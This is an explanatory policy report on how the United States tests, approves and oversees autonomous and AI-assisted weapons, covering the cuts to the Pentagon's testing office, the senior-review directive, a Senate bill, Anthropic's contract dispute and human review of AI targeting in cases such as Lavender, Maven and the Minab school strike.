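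The gun's early test failures helped persuade Congress to create the testing office in 1983, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). In 1989, Congress added the ban on full production before operational testing. If the ban had existed in 1982, the Army could still have bought a few guns for testing, but it would have committed less money before the results came in. The trials still served their main purpose, because no soldier had to depend on the Sergeant York in a war.

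### Drone boats off California

More recent trials have also revealed serious faults. During a US Navy test off California in July 2025, a drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix its software, a second drone boat ran into it, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water, Reuters reported. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat pulling it. The captain went into the water but survived. Reuters attributed the accidents to software failures and human error, and reported that the Pentagon had paused a contract with one of the software suppliers.

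The Wall Street Journal later described another Navy exercise that year, in which more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's software stopped responding to commands. Anduril regards such failures as a normal part of testing. This defence has some merit, since a test that never produces a failure is probably too easy.

The Navy caught these faults before the boats went into combat and before anyone died, though the captain was lucky. But it was already buying the boats in quantity, so it caught the faults late for deciding what to buy. The trials should have come before the large orders, as they do under section 4171 for a major weapon.

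These faults were also easy to notice, whereas a boat that steered perfectly could still mistake a fishing vessel for a warship. The published accounts don't describe any test of how the boats chose targets. They also don't give the total number of trips, so nobody outside the programme can work out a failure rate.

### The office that checks the tests

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the testing office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the deployment of weapons. He also ordered an end to the office's contractor support within seven days and promised to save more than $300 million a year.

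Accounts of the cut vary because they start from different totals. The office had 126 authorised civilian posts, so a reduction to 30 was a cut of about three-quarters. But many posts were empty, and the office had 94 staff, including military personnel, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Measured from that total, the cut was roughly half. Neither total includes the 100 to 200 contractors, who did much of the technical analysis. Authorised civilian posts had risen to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO.

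The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because the office had finished testing some weapons and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. But staff told GAO that they each had more programmes than before, some in fields they didn't know. Military Times reported that electronic warfare was one of these gaps. Jamming, a form of electronic warfare, defeats drones more often than anything else. The reorganisation also closed the directorate that dealt with emerging technologies. For about two months, staff couldn't access the test data that a contractor stored for them.

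The budget has not changed in line with staffing. Congress did not adopt the cut of almost 80% that critics often cite. For 2026 it provided $336 million for operational testing, about $18 million more than the administration had requested, according to Capaccio's *US lawmakers boost key Pentagon test office slashed by Hegseth*. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) shows that the administration has requested only $112.4 million for 2027, which would be a cut of two-thirds. Pentagon officials said in the Department of War's *Honorable Jay Hurst and Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney Hold Press Briefing* that the 2027 budget would triple spending on drones and defences against them.

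The Pentagon argues that the office duplicated the work of the services' own testers and should return to the oversight role Congress gave it. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, partly agreed, calling the office valuable but "burdensome" and saying that scaling it back "might make some sense", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

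William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon purchasing under President Biden, replied that service testers may lack the influence to get a fault fixed when their own commanders want the weapon. Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, said more bluntly, "No testers, no failures." He also described work that matters especially for autonomous weapons, such as designing a sample of test flights that answers the question without using up the budget, and finding ways to test new technology. He doubted that the services had enough people to take over this work. Most small drones were never on the office's list, so losing this expertise may affect them more than the shortening of the list.

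Hegseth has argued more broadly that the Pentagon should "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". He has a point when the only acquisition risk is wasted money. The argument fails when a weapon's target selection is untested, because a drone that attacks friendly troops is itself an operational risk.

GAO concluded that the cuts raise the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings. It did not report a confirmed case, and one year is too short for the effects to show in weapons that take a decade to build. The effects would show sooner in drones, though undocumented faults are hard to trace afterwards. Congress gave the Pentagon 60 days from the passage of the 2026 spending law to explain how the cuts had affected testing, but had received no explanation by May 2026.

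Outsiders now have less information to judge by. On 30 July 2026 the office's director, Amy Henninger, removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its public website. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). This is a real concern, since an enemy who reads that a drone fails under a certain kind of jamming knows which jammer to buy. But the office could leave out such details, as it has long done with classified ones. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross also argue that the law requires a public version.

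Officers and others with a military identity card can still read the trial reports, but journalists, most engineers outside the government and soldiers' families cannot. If the Pentagon announces that a new drone has passed 300 trials, they will be unable to check an official report to see whether any of those trials included a civilian vehicle.

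## Who must approve an autonomous weapon in the United States?

Before the Pentagon develops most kinds of autonomous weapon, three senior officials have to approve the project. Two of those officials and one other have to approve the weapon again before troops can use it. This senior review comes from a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can change without an act of Congress. The review doesn't cover automated air defences such as Patriot, which have the best-documented accidents. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive, and a Senate committee voted to write the review into law.

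### No rule that a human must be in the loop

American policy allows autonomous weapons and doesn't require a person to approve every attack, according to the Congressional Research Service, though people often say otherwise. The directive requires engineers to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment before launch, by deciding when, where and why to use the weapon. For example, she might send a radar-hunting drone over a stretch of coast where she knows all the radars are the enemy's, and let it choose among them.

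Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office in charge of the 2023 revision, said the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. It is easy to think otherwise, because American practice seems to have been stricter than the rule. For instance, Altius crews reportedly approve each attack, but a commander could change that practice without breaking any general ban.

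The Pentagon has never defined exactly what "appropriate" means. A 2018 American government paper called it a flexible term because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon and the setting. This is reasonable, since a rule strict enough for a drone over a city would leave a ship defenceless against a volley of missiles. But a standard this flexible is hard to break, so a lot depends on the officials who apply it to each weapon.

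### A truck-hunting drone goes through the flowchart

Suppose the Army wants a loitering munition that hunts supply trucks 60 km behind enemy lines. The crew sets a search area and a time limit, then launches it. It has no radio because the enemy jams signals so heavily there, and its software chooses which truck to hit.

The Department of Defense directive contains a flowchart for working out whether a weapon needs senior review. It comes down to four questions:

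1. Does an earlier senior approval already cover the weapon, or does the Army intend to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon? No. It is new, and it selects its own targets.
2. Does it defend a base, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people aboard, by hitting incoming equipment while an operator can stop it? No. It goes out to attack, and nobody can stop it.
3. Does it defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels in the same supervised way? No.
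4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment? No. It carries explosives.

If the answer to all four questions is no, the munition needs senior review. For a small programme like this one, the first approval comes after engineers finish a preliminary design, and the second comes before fielding.

| | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
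| Human judgment | The design allows it | The controls, doctrine and training have been shown to allow it |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Protections are in place, and someone is watching for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, and engineers can reprogram it quickly |
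| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The first approval would depend mainly on the munition's design. The munition has no radio, so it can't request instructions from an operator. If it finds no truck within the time and area the commander set, it has to end the engagement by itself, perhaps by diving into an empty field. The design and the plan for using the munition must also account for the risk to anything that isn't a target, such as ambulances, buses and farm trucks on a supply road.

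The second approval requires evidence, but the directive doesn't set a number of trials or an acceptable error rate. Under the directive, the standard should match the potential consequences of an unintended attack. If the munition passed 300 independent trials without a mistake, its error rate could still be as high as 1%. The three officials might accept that rate for a desert road used only by an army and reject it for a road full of refugees. A fixed number would be easier to enforce but wrong for many weapons.

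The review is only as strict as the officials who conduct it, and they work for a defense secretary who wants weapons quickly. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the three officials who approve development, and he has emphasised that the Pentagon used too little AI in the past. A working group with members from seven parts of the Pentagon, including its lawyers and the testing office, advises the three officials but has no vote.

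The directive also calls for AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, but some evidence suggests that project teams treat these as optional. In the Government Accountability Office's survey of ten AI projects, four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's tenets of responsible AI, KJZZ reported. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not an instruction. The ten projects included surveillance and planning tools, so the survey doesn't show that any weapon passed a senior review without meeting the principles.

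The Army needs both approvals again if it later changes the munition's software, targets or operating area so much that the munition falls outside the original approval. Retraining the software to attack fishing boats used as transports would presumably require new approvals, but a monthly update that made it slightly better at recognising trucks presumably wouldn't. The directive requires testers to check that an update hasn't weakened critical safety features, but its only threshold for a new review is that the changed system is "substantially" different. A broadly worded first approval could therefore cover many later changes.

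The munition would need the second approval even if the Pentagon called it a prototype. Fielding includes any operational use, regardless of how the Pentagon bought the weapon, and excludes only testing, exercises and experiments. Project Agincourt's leaders want to judge drones partly by their results in combat. They could try the munition in exercises without approval to field it, but a strike on a real enemy convoy is hard to describe as anything but operational use.

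### Weapons that skip the review

The truck hunter would be semi-autonomous if it had a radio and an operator selected each truck. It would then not need senior review, provided it had no mode in which it was meant to work autonomously. The Congressional Research Service describes the review as covering some semi-autonomous weapons too, but the directive exempts any without such a mode.

That exemption has a weak point because it depends on what the Pentagon intends. A drone might have all the software it needs to choose its own targets, while the service buying it says that operators will always choose them. The directive requires review for a weapon with both kinds of mode, and it forbids commanders from using a weapon autonomously without the right approval. But if the autonomous function is present and unused, the service can argue that it intends no such mode. The three officials would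 then review the drone only if someone later asked to switch the function on.

The exemption for defending bases and ships appears to cover Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx when an operator can stop them. There are good reasons to exempt them, since armed forces have decades of experience with these weapons and the people they protect could die while an operator decides. But Patriot was being used for this kind of defense when it killed three airmen in 2003. The exemption applies only to weapons that target equipment and not people, but that limit wouldn't have prevented the deaths, because Patriot's software had labelled the airmen's two aircraft as missiles.

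Exempt weapons must still undergo realistic testing, however the Pentagon buys them. This requirement matters most for small drones, many of which fall outside the testing law for major programmes. But no official at under secretary level has to confirm that the tests were good enough.

Software that isn't part of a weapon falls outside the directive. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software that combines sensor data, picks targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system. Under the current rules, a program could propose 200 targets an hour to a tired officer who accepts them all, and the missiles that hit them would still count as semi-autonomous. CSIS's change would cover such a program, but it could also require three busy officials to review a lot of ordinary planning software. A narrower rule might cover only software that nominates targets.

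### How many weapons have been reviewed?

In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review. By August 2023, a senior official had said that the process had started but the details were classified, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The Pentagon wouldn't say which weapons it had reviewed or whether it had approved any. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States had or was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

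The zero in 2019 is hard to interpret. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed review, or perhaps engineers had kept an operator in their designs to avoid the paperwork, in which case the review was slowing the adoption of autonomous weapons without rejecting any. Some officials may also not have known how to begin. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that the old directive hadn't made clear whom to talk to, and that the revision set up the procedure for a review. Horowitz described the new working group as a clearing house for people unsure whether their system needed review.

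Asked about secrecy, the Pentagon said that the directive allows it to field autonomous weapons safely, responsibly and lawfully, and that it couldn't discuss particular systems. The official who spoke in August 2023 added that the Pentagon was putting the new version's rigour into practice. A yearly count of approvals, refusals and waivers would show whether the review ever stops anything, and an enemy would learn very little from it. Secrecy about how a weapon recognises its targets is easy to justify, because an enemy could use the details to fool it.

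Congress is entitled to more information than the public. A law passed for fiscal year 2025 requires the Pentagon to report to the defence committees each year, until the end of 2029, on which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

Another law, for fiscal year 2026, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives the review. The deputy secretary of defense can grant a waiver in cases of "urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials asks for it. The directive doesn't define urgent need or put a time limit on the waiver. There is a strong case for allowing waivers, since a force under attack may need a weapon within days. A waiver removes only the two approvals and their checklists, so the separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply. The danger is that no senior official then has to check that those requirements were met.

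### What the lawyers look for

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon needs a legal review when a service plans to buy or modify it, even if it is exempt from senior review. The lawyers must consider all applicable domestic and international law, especially the law of war.

In these reviews, lawyers usually consider whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody could direct it at a military target. A rifle passes easily, even though a soldier can commit murder with one, because the lawyers judge the weapon in its intended use. The commander still has to judge each attack.

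The two judgments are harder to separate for the truck hunter. Whether anyone can direct it at military targets depends on how well its software distinguishes an army truck from a farmer's, and a lawyer can't learn that from the design. She needs test results, and if the testers never put a farm truck on the range, she has little evidence. The law of war also doesn't set a maximum error rate, so a weapon could be lawful and still make more mistakes than a sensible commander would accept.

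### Counting delay as a risk

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the approval of weapons and equipment that stop drones. Much of this equipment, such as hand-held jammers, has no autonomy. But the memorandum matters for autonomous weapons because a supervised weapon that defends a base against drones is exempt from senior review, which leaves safety and legal reviews among the main checks on it.

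According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. The memorandum also made several specific changes:

- A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need.
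- Officials should give interim approval when testing shows that the risk is low or manageable.
- An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's work against drones.
- If an official doesn't answer within 30 days, the person who made the request must tell Hegseth's office.

Most of this is sensible. If the Army has already tested a jammer, the Air Force learns little by repeating the test, and soldiers may die in the meantime. The ban on repeat reviews applies only to the same configuration, according to the Pentagon announcement carried in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. A weapon with new targeting software could reasonably count as a new configuration, but it would also have to create a new risk to be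 reviewed again. The announcement adds that the memorandum doesn't change the rules for using counter-drone weapons or permit anyone to break the law or compromise safety.

Ten days may be enough to review a net gun, but the limit is riskier for software that learns from examples. A lawyer reviewing an interceptor that chooses its own targets may need to find out whether the tests included friendly drones and light aircraft. The ten days don't start until she has the necessary information, so she can protect herself by asking for more, but she would have to be willing to delay the review under a memorandum that treats delay as a danger.

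Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth then issued a corrected copy dated 5 November. It requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Hegseth removed references to a deputy general counsel assigned to uncrewed-systems programmes, who would have helped coordinate legal support and a "fielding review". Services now send their completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser.

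The Pentagon didn't immediately explain the change. It may only have corrected a mistake about who does what. Removing the sentence about the fielding review leaves less in writing about who is responsible for such reviews, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon has abolished them.

### The revision due in September

Trump's memorandum of 5 June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, so the new text was due on 3 September 2026. No new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the rules. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a revision without releasing it. By law it must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, so Congress should learn of a revision even if it isn't published.

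The White House memorandum is unclear about what the revision should do. It directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could mean fewer approvals or shorter ones. It also requires AI to be controllable, defined as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. If this applies to each munition in flight, the truck hunter does not meet the requirement, because nobody can monitor it after launch. If it applies to the whole fleet, the Army could comply by studying the results and correcting the software before the next launch. That would be much easier, but it would not protect people near a drone that has already gone wrong.

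Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and Marine Corps veteran, objected to the short deadline in a letter to Hegseth on 12 June. Gallego (2026) warned that an accident could lead a host country to restrict American forces' use of its bases or airspace. An enemy would therefore have a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. Gallego also asked whether the group that develops and buys the Pentagon's autonomous drones had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

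Ninety days is enough time to clarify some definitions. Just Security argues that the directive needs only that kind of update, such as guidance on how tightly a "specific target group" must stay together. Ninety days would be very little time to redesign the review and work out how the changes would affect accidents. Reviewing the directive every year, as the memorandum orders, could help because the Pentagon could correct a bad change within a year, but it would also give officials a yearly chance to loosen the rules.

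### The Senate committee's bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the 2027 defence policy bill on 10 June. The bill would put the existing review into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it by rewriting its own directive. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

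The bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds conditions that would make it more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, receive adequate data about what it is doing, and intervene or end an attack. A fail-safe would have to let them take manual control. The weapon would also have to keep records of the data and logic it used to choose targets.

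The truck hunter would have trouble meeting these conditions. It has no radio, so its crew couldn't supervise it or take control after launch, and its explosion would destroy its records. A strict reading would therefore prohibit the kind of weapon that makes autonomy attractive under heavy jamming. Pentagon lawyers might reply that choosing the area and time limit is a form of supervision. Congress would do better to settle this in the bill than to leave it to the lawyers, because the two readings would allow very different weapons.

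The bill would also put testing criteria into law. The testing office would have to make sure that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions and against an enemy who adapts, and that they are robust enough to minimise failures. This would be a large job for the office, and the administration wants to cut its budget by two-thirds.

A cheaper provision, which may be at least as useful, would require the Pentagon to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A single unit may never see a mistake that its drones make once in 500 strikes. But fifty units making 100 strikes each would see about ten such mistakes between them, and an analyst with all their reports might notice a pattern. The record would work only if people recognised mistakes and reported them, and commanders may be reluctant to report them if they expect to be blamed.

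The bill would prohibit using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit. This gap is significant because a president who personally decides to launch could still be relying on software for the list of targets.

Most of these provisions come from the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee's Republican majority included the language in its own draft, so a legal review process has some support in both parties.

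The bill has made little progress since then. A vote to begin debate in the full Senate failed on 14 July, and the Senate had not taken the bill up again by mid-November, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise, which Congress could pass before the end of the year. If the compromise doesn't become law before 3 January 2027, both bills expire.

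Democrats won majorities in both houses on 3 November and take over the committees on 3 January. Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, so the provisions would have a good chance of returning in next year's bill. A delay would still matter, because the Pentagon could revise the directive and approve weapons under the new version in the meantime. In December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported weak support in the bill for the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, but that is a separate provision, so the report is weak evidence about the review's prospects.

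### Anthropic's refusal

A supplier can also act as a check by refusing to sell its product for certain uses. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to do this in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to remove from its contract with the company safeguards against using Anthropic's models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. Anthropic refused. In February and March the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company, and the dispute became a legal battle.

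The Pentagon argues that the government, rather than its suppliers, should decide how the military uses AI. The White House memorandum of June states that no company should be able to block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. It makes commanders and agency heads accountable for how they use AI. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a weapon, but neither has much control over a company's terms of service. A supplier that could switch off its software during a war would also be a serious military weakness.

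Part of the argument for Anthropic's position is that a developer has usually seen its model fail in ways that a buyer hasn't, and a use can be lawful without the software being reliable enough for it. Refusing a use in the contract also addresses the worry about sudden shutdowns in the middle of a battle fairly well, because the Pentagon knows the limits before it signs and can buy something else. It doesn't answer the objection that a private company would be making military policy, especially if that company were the only supplier of a model the Pentagon needed.

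A supplier's refusal is a weak check on autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon can turn to a competitor that accepts its terms and many of these weapons don't need a model like Claude. The Harpy matches radar signals against a list, and Russia's V2U reportedly uses a small object-recognition network. The refusal may have been more useful as a warning, since officials had reason to ask why a company would risk a government contract over autonomous weapons.

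Trump's memorandum makes such refusals riskier for companies. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies, though agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. CFR notes that many people see this as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

The Senate bill is also more important because the Pentagon prefers contracts that allow "any lawful use". Pentagon policy currently requires senior review, but the law does not. If the Pentagon dropped the policy, a supplier that had agreed to any lawful use could not object under that clause. If Congress passed the bill, fielding a weapon without a required review would be unlawful, so the clause would no longer cover it.

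## Does human approval still work as a check in combat?

A senior review or a supplier's refusal comes months or years before a strike. Once a weapon is in service, the remaining checks are a commander's orders and, for most strikes, a person who approves each target. That person is useful only if they can find information the software didn't provide and can reject the target. In the 2026 war against Iran, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One of the buildings they hit was a primary school, although their commander said that people made the final decisions.

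### Orders that still apply after launch

*Rules of engagement* are orders that state when, where and against whom troops may use force. For example, they might require a pilot to see a vehicle before firing at it, or a general to approve any strike near a hospital.

Targeting doctrine sets out how staff find, check and approve targets before an attack. The latest public American edition is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). A separate 2016 manual covers target development, which means establishing what a place is and whether forces may attack it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*, the manual warns in bold type that careless work at this stage can, in extreme cases, cause strategic harm to the United States and its allies.

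Limits on area and time matter most for autonomous weapons, because nobody approves their individual attacks. Kahn describes target-recognition software, now in development, that would let operators define a set of targets and a "kill box", the area in which the weapon may attack them. Suppose a commander lets a munition search a stretch of road for military trucks for 30 minutes, and four civilian trucks pass every ten minutes. The munition could encounter 12 civilian trucks, compared with 48 in two hours. The shorter limit reduces the danger even if the software is poor at telling military trucks from civilian ones.

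Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, argues that the Pentagon should stop fixating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon and define human judgment across the whole engagement. This makes sense for a munition without a radio, since all the judgment comes before launch. But the commander then relies on what she knew at launch, and a column of refugees may have arrived on the road since.

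American doctrine makes commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever automated tools they use. They must direct attacks at military targets, take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Convicting someone of a war crime is harder, because it usually depends on what that person knew or intended. Coco points out that an operator who trusted a machine too much may not have recognised its error, and so may lack the guilty state of mind the crime requires. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) argues that the law on who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person has not caught up with the weapons in service.

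Kahn is more optimistic and expects militaries to write rules assigning responsibility for autonomous weapons, as they do for ships that run aground. A captain can lose her command over a grounding without committing a crime. An army could similarly discipline careless commanders long before the courts settle the harder questions, but it would have to investigate honestly and be willing to say who was at fault.

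### The doctrine of April 2026

The American military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg later read the unreleased document, according to its report carried by NDTV. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning a person initiates actions. A new chapter describes future systems in which AI initiates actions "with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and rivals' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

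The doctrine's forecast doesn't order or approve any weapon, and a new drone that found and attacked targets on its own would still need senior review. But officers use doctrine when they plan, train and decide what equipment to ask for, so the forecast could make such weapons more likely.

The document also warns that forces must avoid "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and an appendix on past attempts at automation states that automation is no replacement for human thinking. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but doesn't provide any.

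The forecast and the warnings are hard to reconcile. The doctrine gives speed as a reason for more autonomy, but speed also removes the time for oversight. Like an operator with too many drones to watch, an officer can't check 500 actions an hour, even if the doctrine describes her as monitoring them.

Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The statement is about the present, so it doesn't contradict a chapter about the future. It also doesn't define which decisions are "critical". Patriot and Aegis have automatic modes, but the Pentagon may not count their fixed rules as AI.

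In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, commanders distinguish AI that supports the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) from AI that controls it. The distinction is reasonable but hard for outsiders to apply, because an officer who accepts every AI proposal is still formally in control. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

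### Lavender and Gospel

The best evidence on how human approval works in war comes from decision-support systems, which only propose targets and so aren't autonomous weapons. Israel has used two in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender searches data on people to find suspected militants.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published an article in which unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described software called Lavender. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that a check of several hundred names had found about 10% to be wrong. They also said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

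If the 10% held for the whole list, the software wrongly marked 3,700 people. The reported check would have caught very few of them. It would have caught the error if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not if Lavender had confused another man with a militant.

The Israeli army denied the account. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and not a list of people it could attack, and that analysts had to verify each target independently.

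Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they write that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. They make this point in a footnote and don't examine the controversy further.

The level of confidence that commanders require can greatly affect how many people are wrongly marked as militants. In a hypothetical example, software scores each person from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. If commanders accept only scores above 90, they get 1,000 names, of which 5% are wrong. If they accept scores above 70, they get 5,000 names, of which 20% are wrong. Lowering the threshold, with no change to the software, raises the number of people wrongly marked from 50 to 1,000.

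A commander who knows that 20% of the machine's names are wrong and approves strikes anyway has decided to accept the deaths. This isn't automation bias, because he understands how accurate the machine is. Better training in questioning software would not change his decision, but stricter rules of engagement could.

The two accounts of Lavender could both be partly true, because a lower threshold gives reviewers more names and less time for each. Records of the scores and of how long each review took would help settle this, but the army hasn't published them. Without them, the evidence consists of anonymous officers' accounts, the army's statements in its own defense, and newspaper reports.

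### A thousand targets in a day

The American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, then classifies possible targets and recommends weapons for them. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Maven also uses Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike.

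Kahn and colleagues cite research on units that used Maven before 2026, such as the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Twenty people reportedly matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the Iran war, Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

These figures describe speed and staffing, not error rates. Military Times cites Pentagon data suggesting that Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60% of the time. If that is right, a reviewer who only checks the software's identifications still has many errors to catch.

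The military hasn't published how many people reviewed targets on the first day of the war. As an illustration, suppose 20 reviewers each worked a 12-hour shift and cleared 1,000 targets between them:

- Time available: 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 person-minutes
- Time for each target: 14,400 ÷ 1,000 = 14.4 minutes

If two people had to agree on every target, each of them would have about seven minutes, before allowing for meals and handovers.

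Fourteen minutes is more than 40 times as long as the review that officers described for Lavender, and it's enough time to look at a recent satellite image or search for a building's name online. Reviewers could also spend more time on harder targets. If they cleared 900 straightforward targets in five minutes each, they would have 99 minutes for each of the other 100. But a person or software has to decide which targets are straightforward, and a school that the database lists as a naval base would probably be classed as straightforward.

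The average may also be misleading because many targets in Iran were fixed sites that staff could have prepared long before the war. Reviewers would then have had much more than 14 minutes for each one, spread over years. In that case, when somebody last checked a site matters more than how long reviewers had on the day of the strike.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Other counts are as high as about 170.

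Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from a Bloomberg investigation published in September. Bloomberg spoke to unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. Many news outlets have relayed the story without adding a separate source.

The officials described a series of smaller failures. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a military site, although walls and separate entrances had divided it from the base by about 2017. An intelligence analyst noted changes at the site in 2019 but entered them in a system that wasn't connected to the targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026). The school also had its own website. This part of the account is fairly well supported, since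 people briefed on the preliminary findings had already told CNN in March that the coordinates came from outdated intelligence.

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* repeats a New York Times finding that officials had used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. Images of that age would date from about 2019, but commercial images from 2018 reportedly already showed a football field and brightly painted structures. Perhaps the targeting images were older than reported, or nobody looked at them closely.

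The officials also blamed over-reliance on AI. Some staff at Central Command apparently expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. People familiar with the company's contracts said that the government was responsible for the quality of the data. If both accounts are right, staff were relying on Maven for a check that nobody had required it to perform. That would be institutional over-trust, which could have happened even if Maven worked as designed.

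None of this establishes that AI chose the school. A Tomahawk flies to a target people have assigned it, so any part that AI played came earlier, in how the school got onto the target list and stayed there. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. Even if it did, the software may only have passed on what the database contained. Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person made the final decision, but he did not claim to have seen the inquiry's report.

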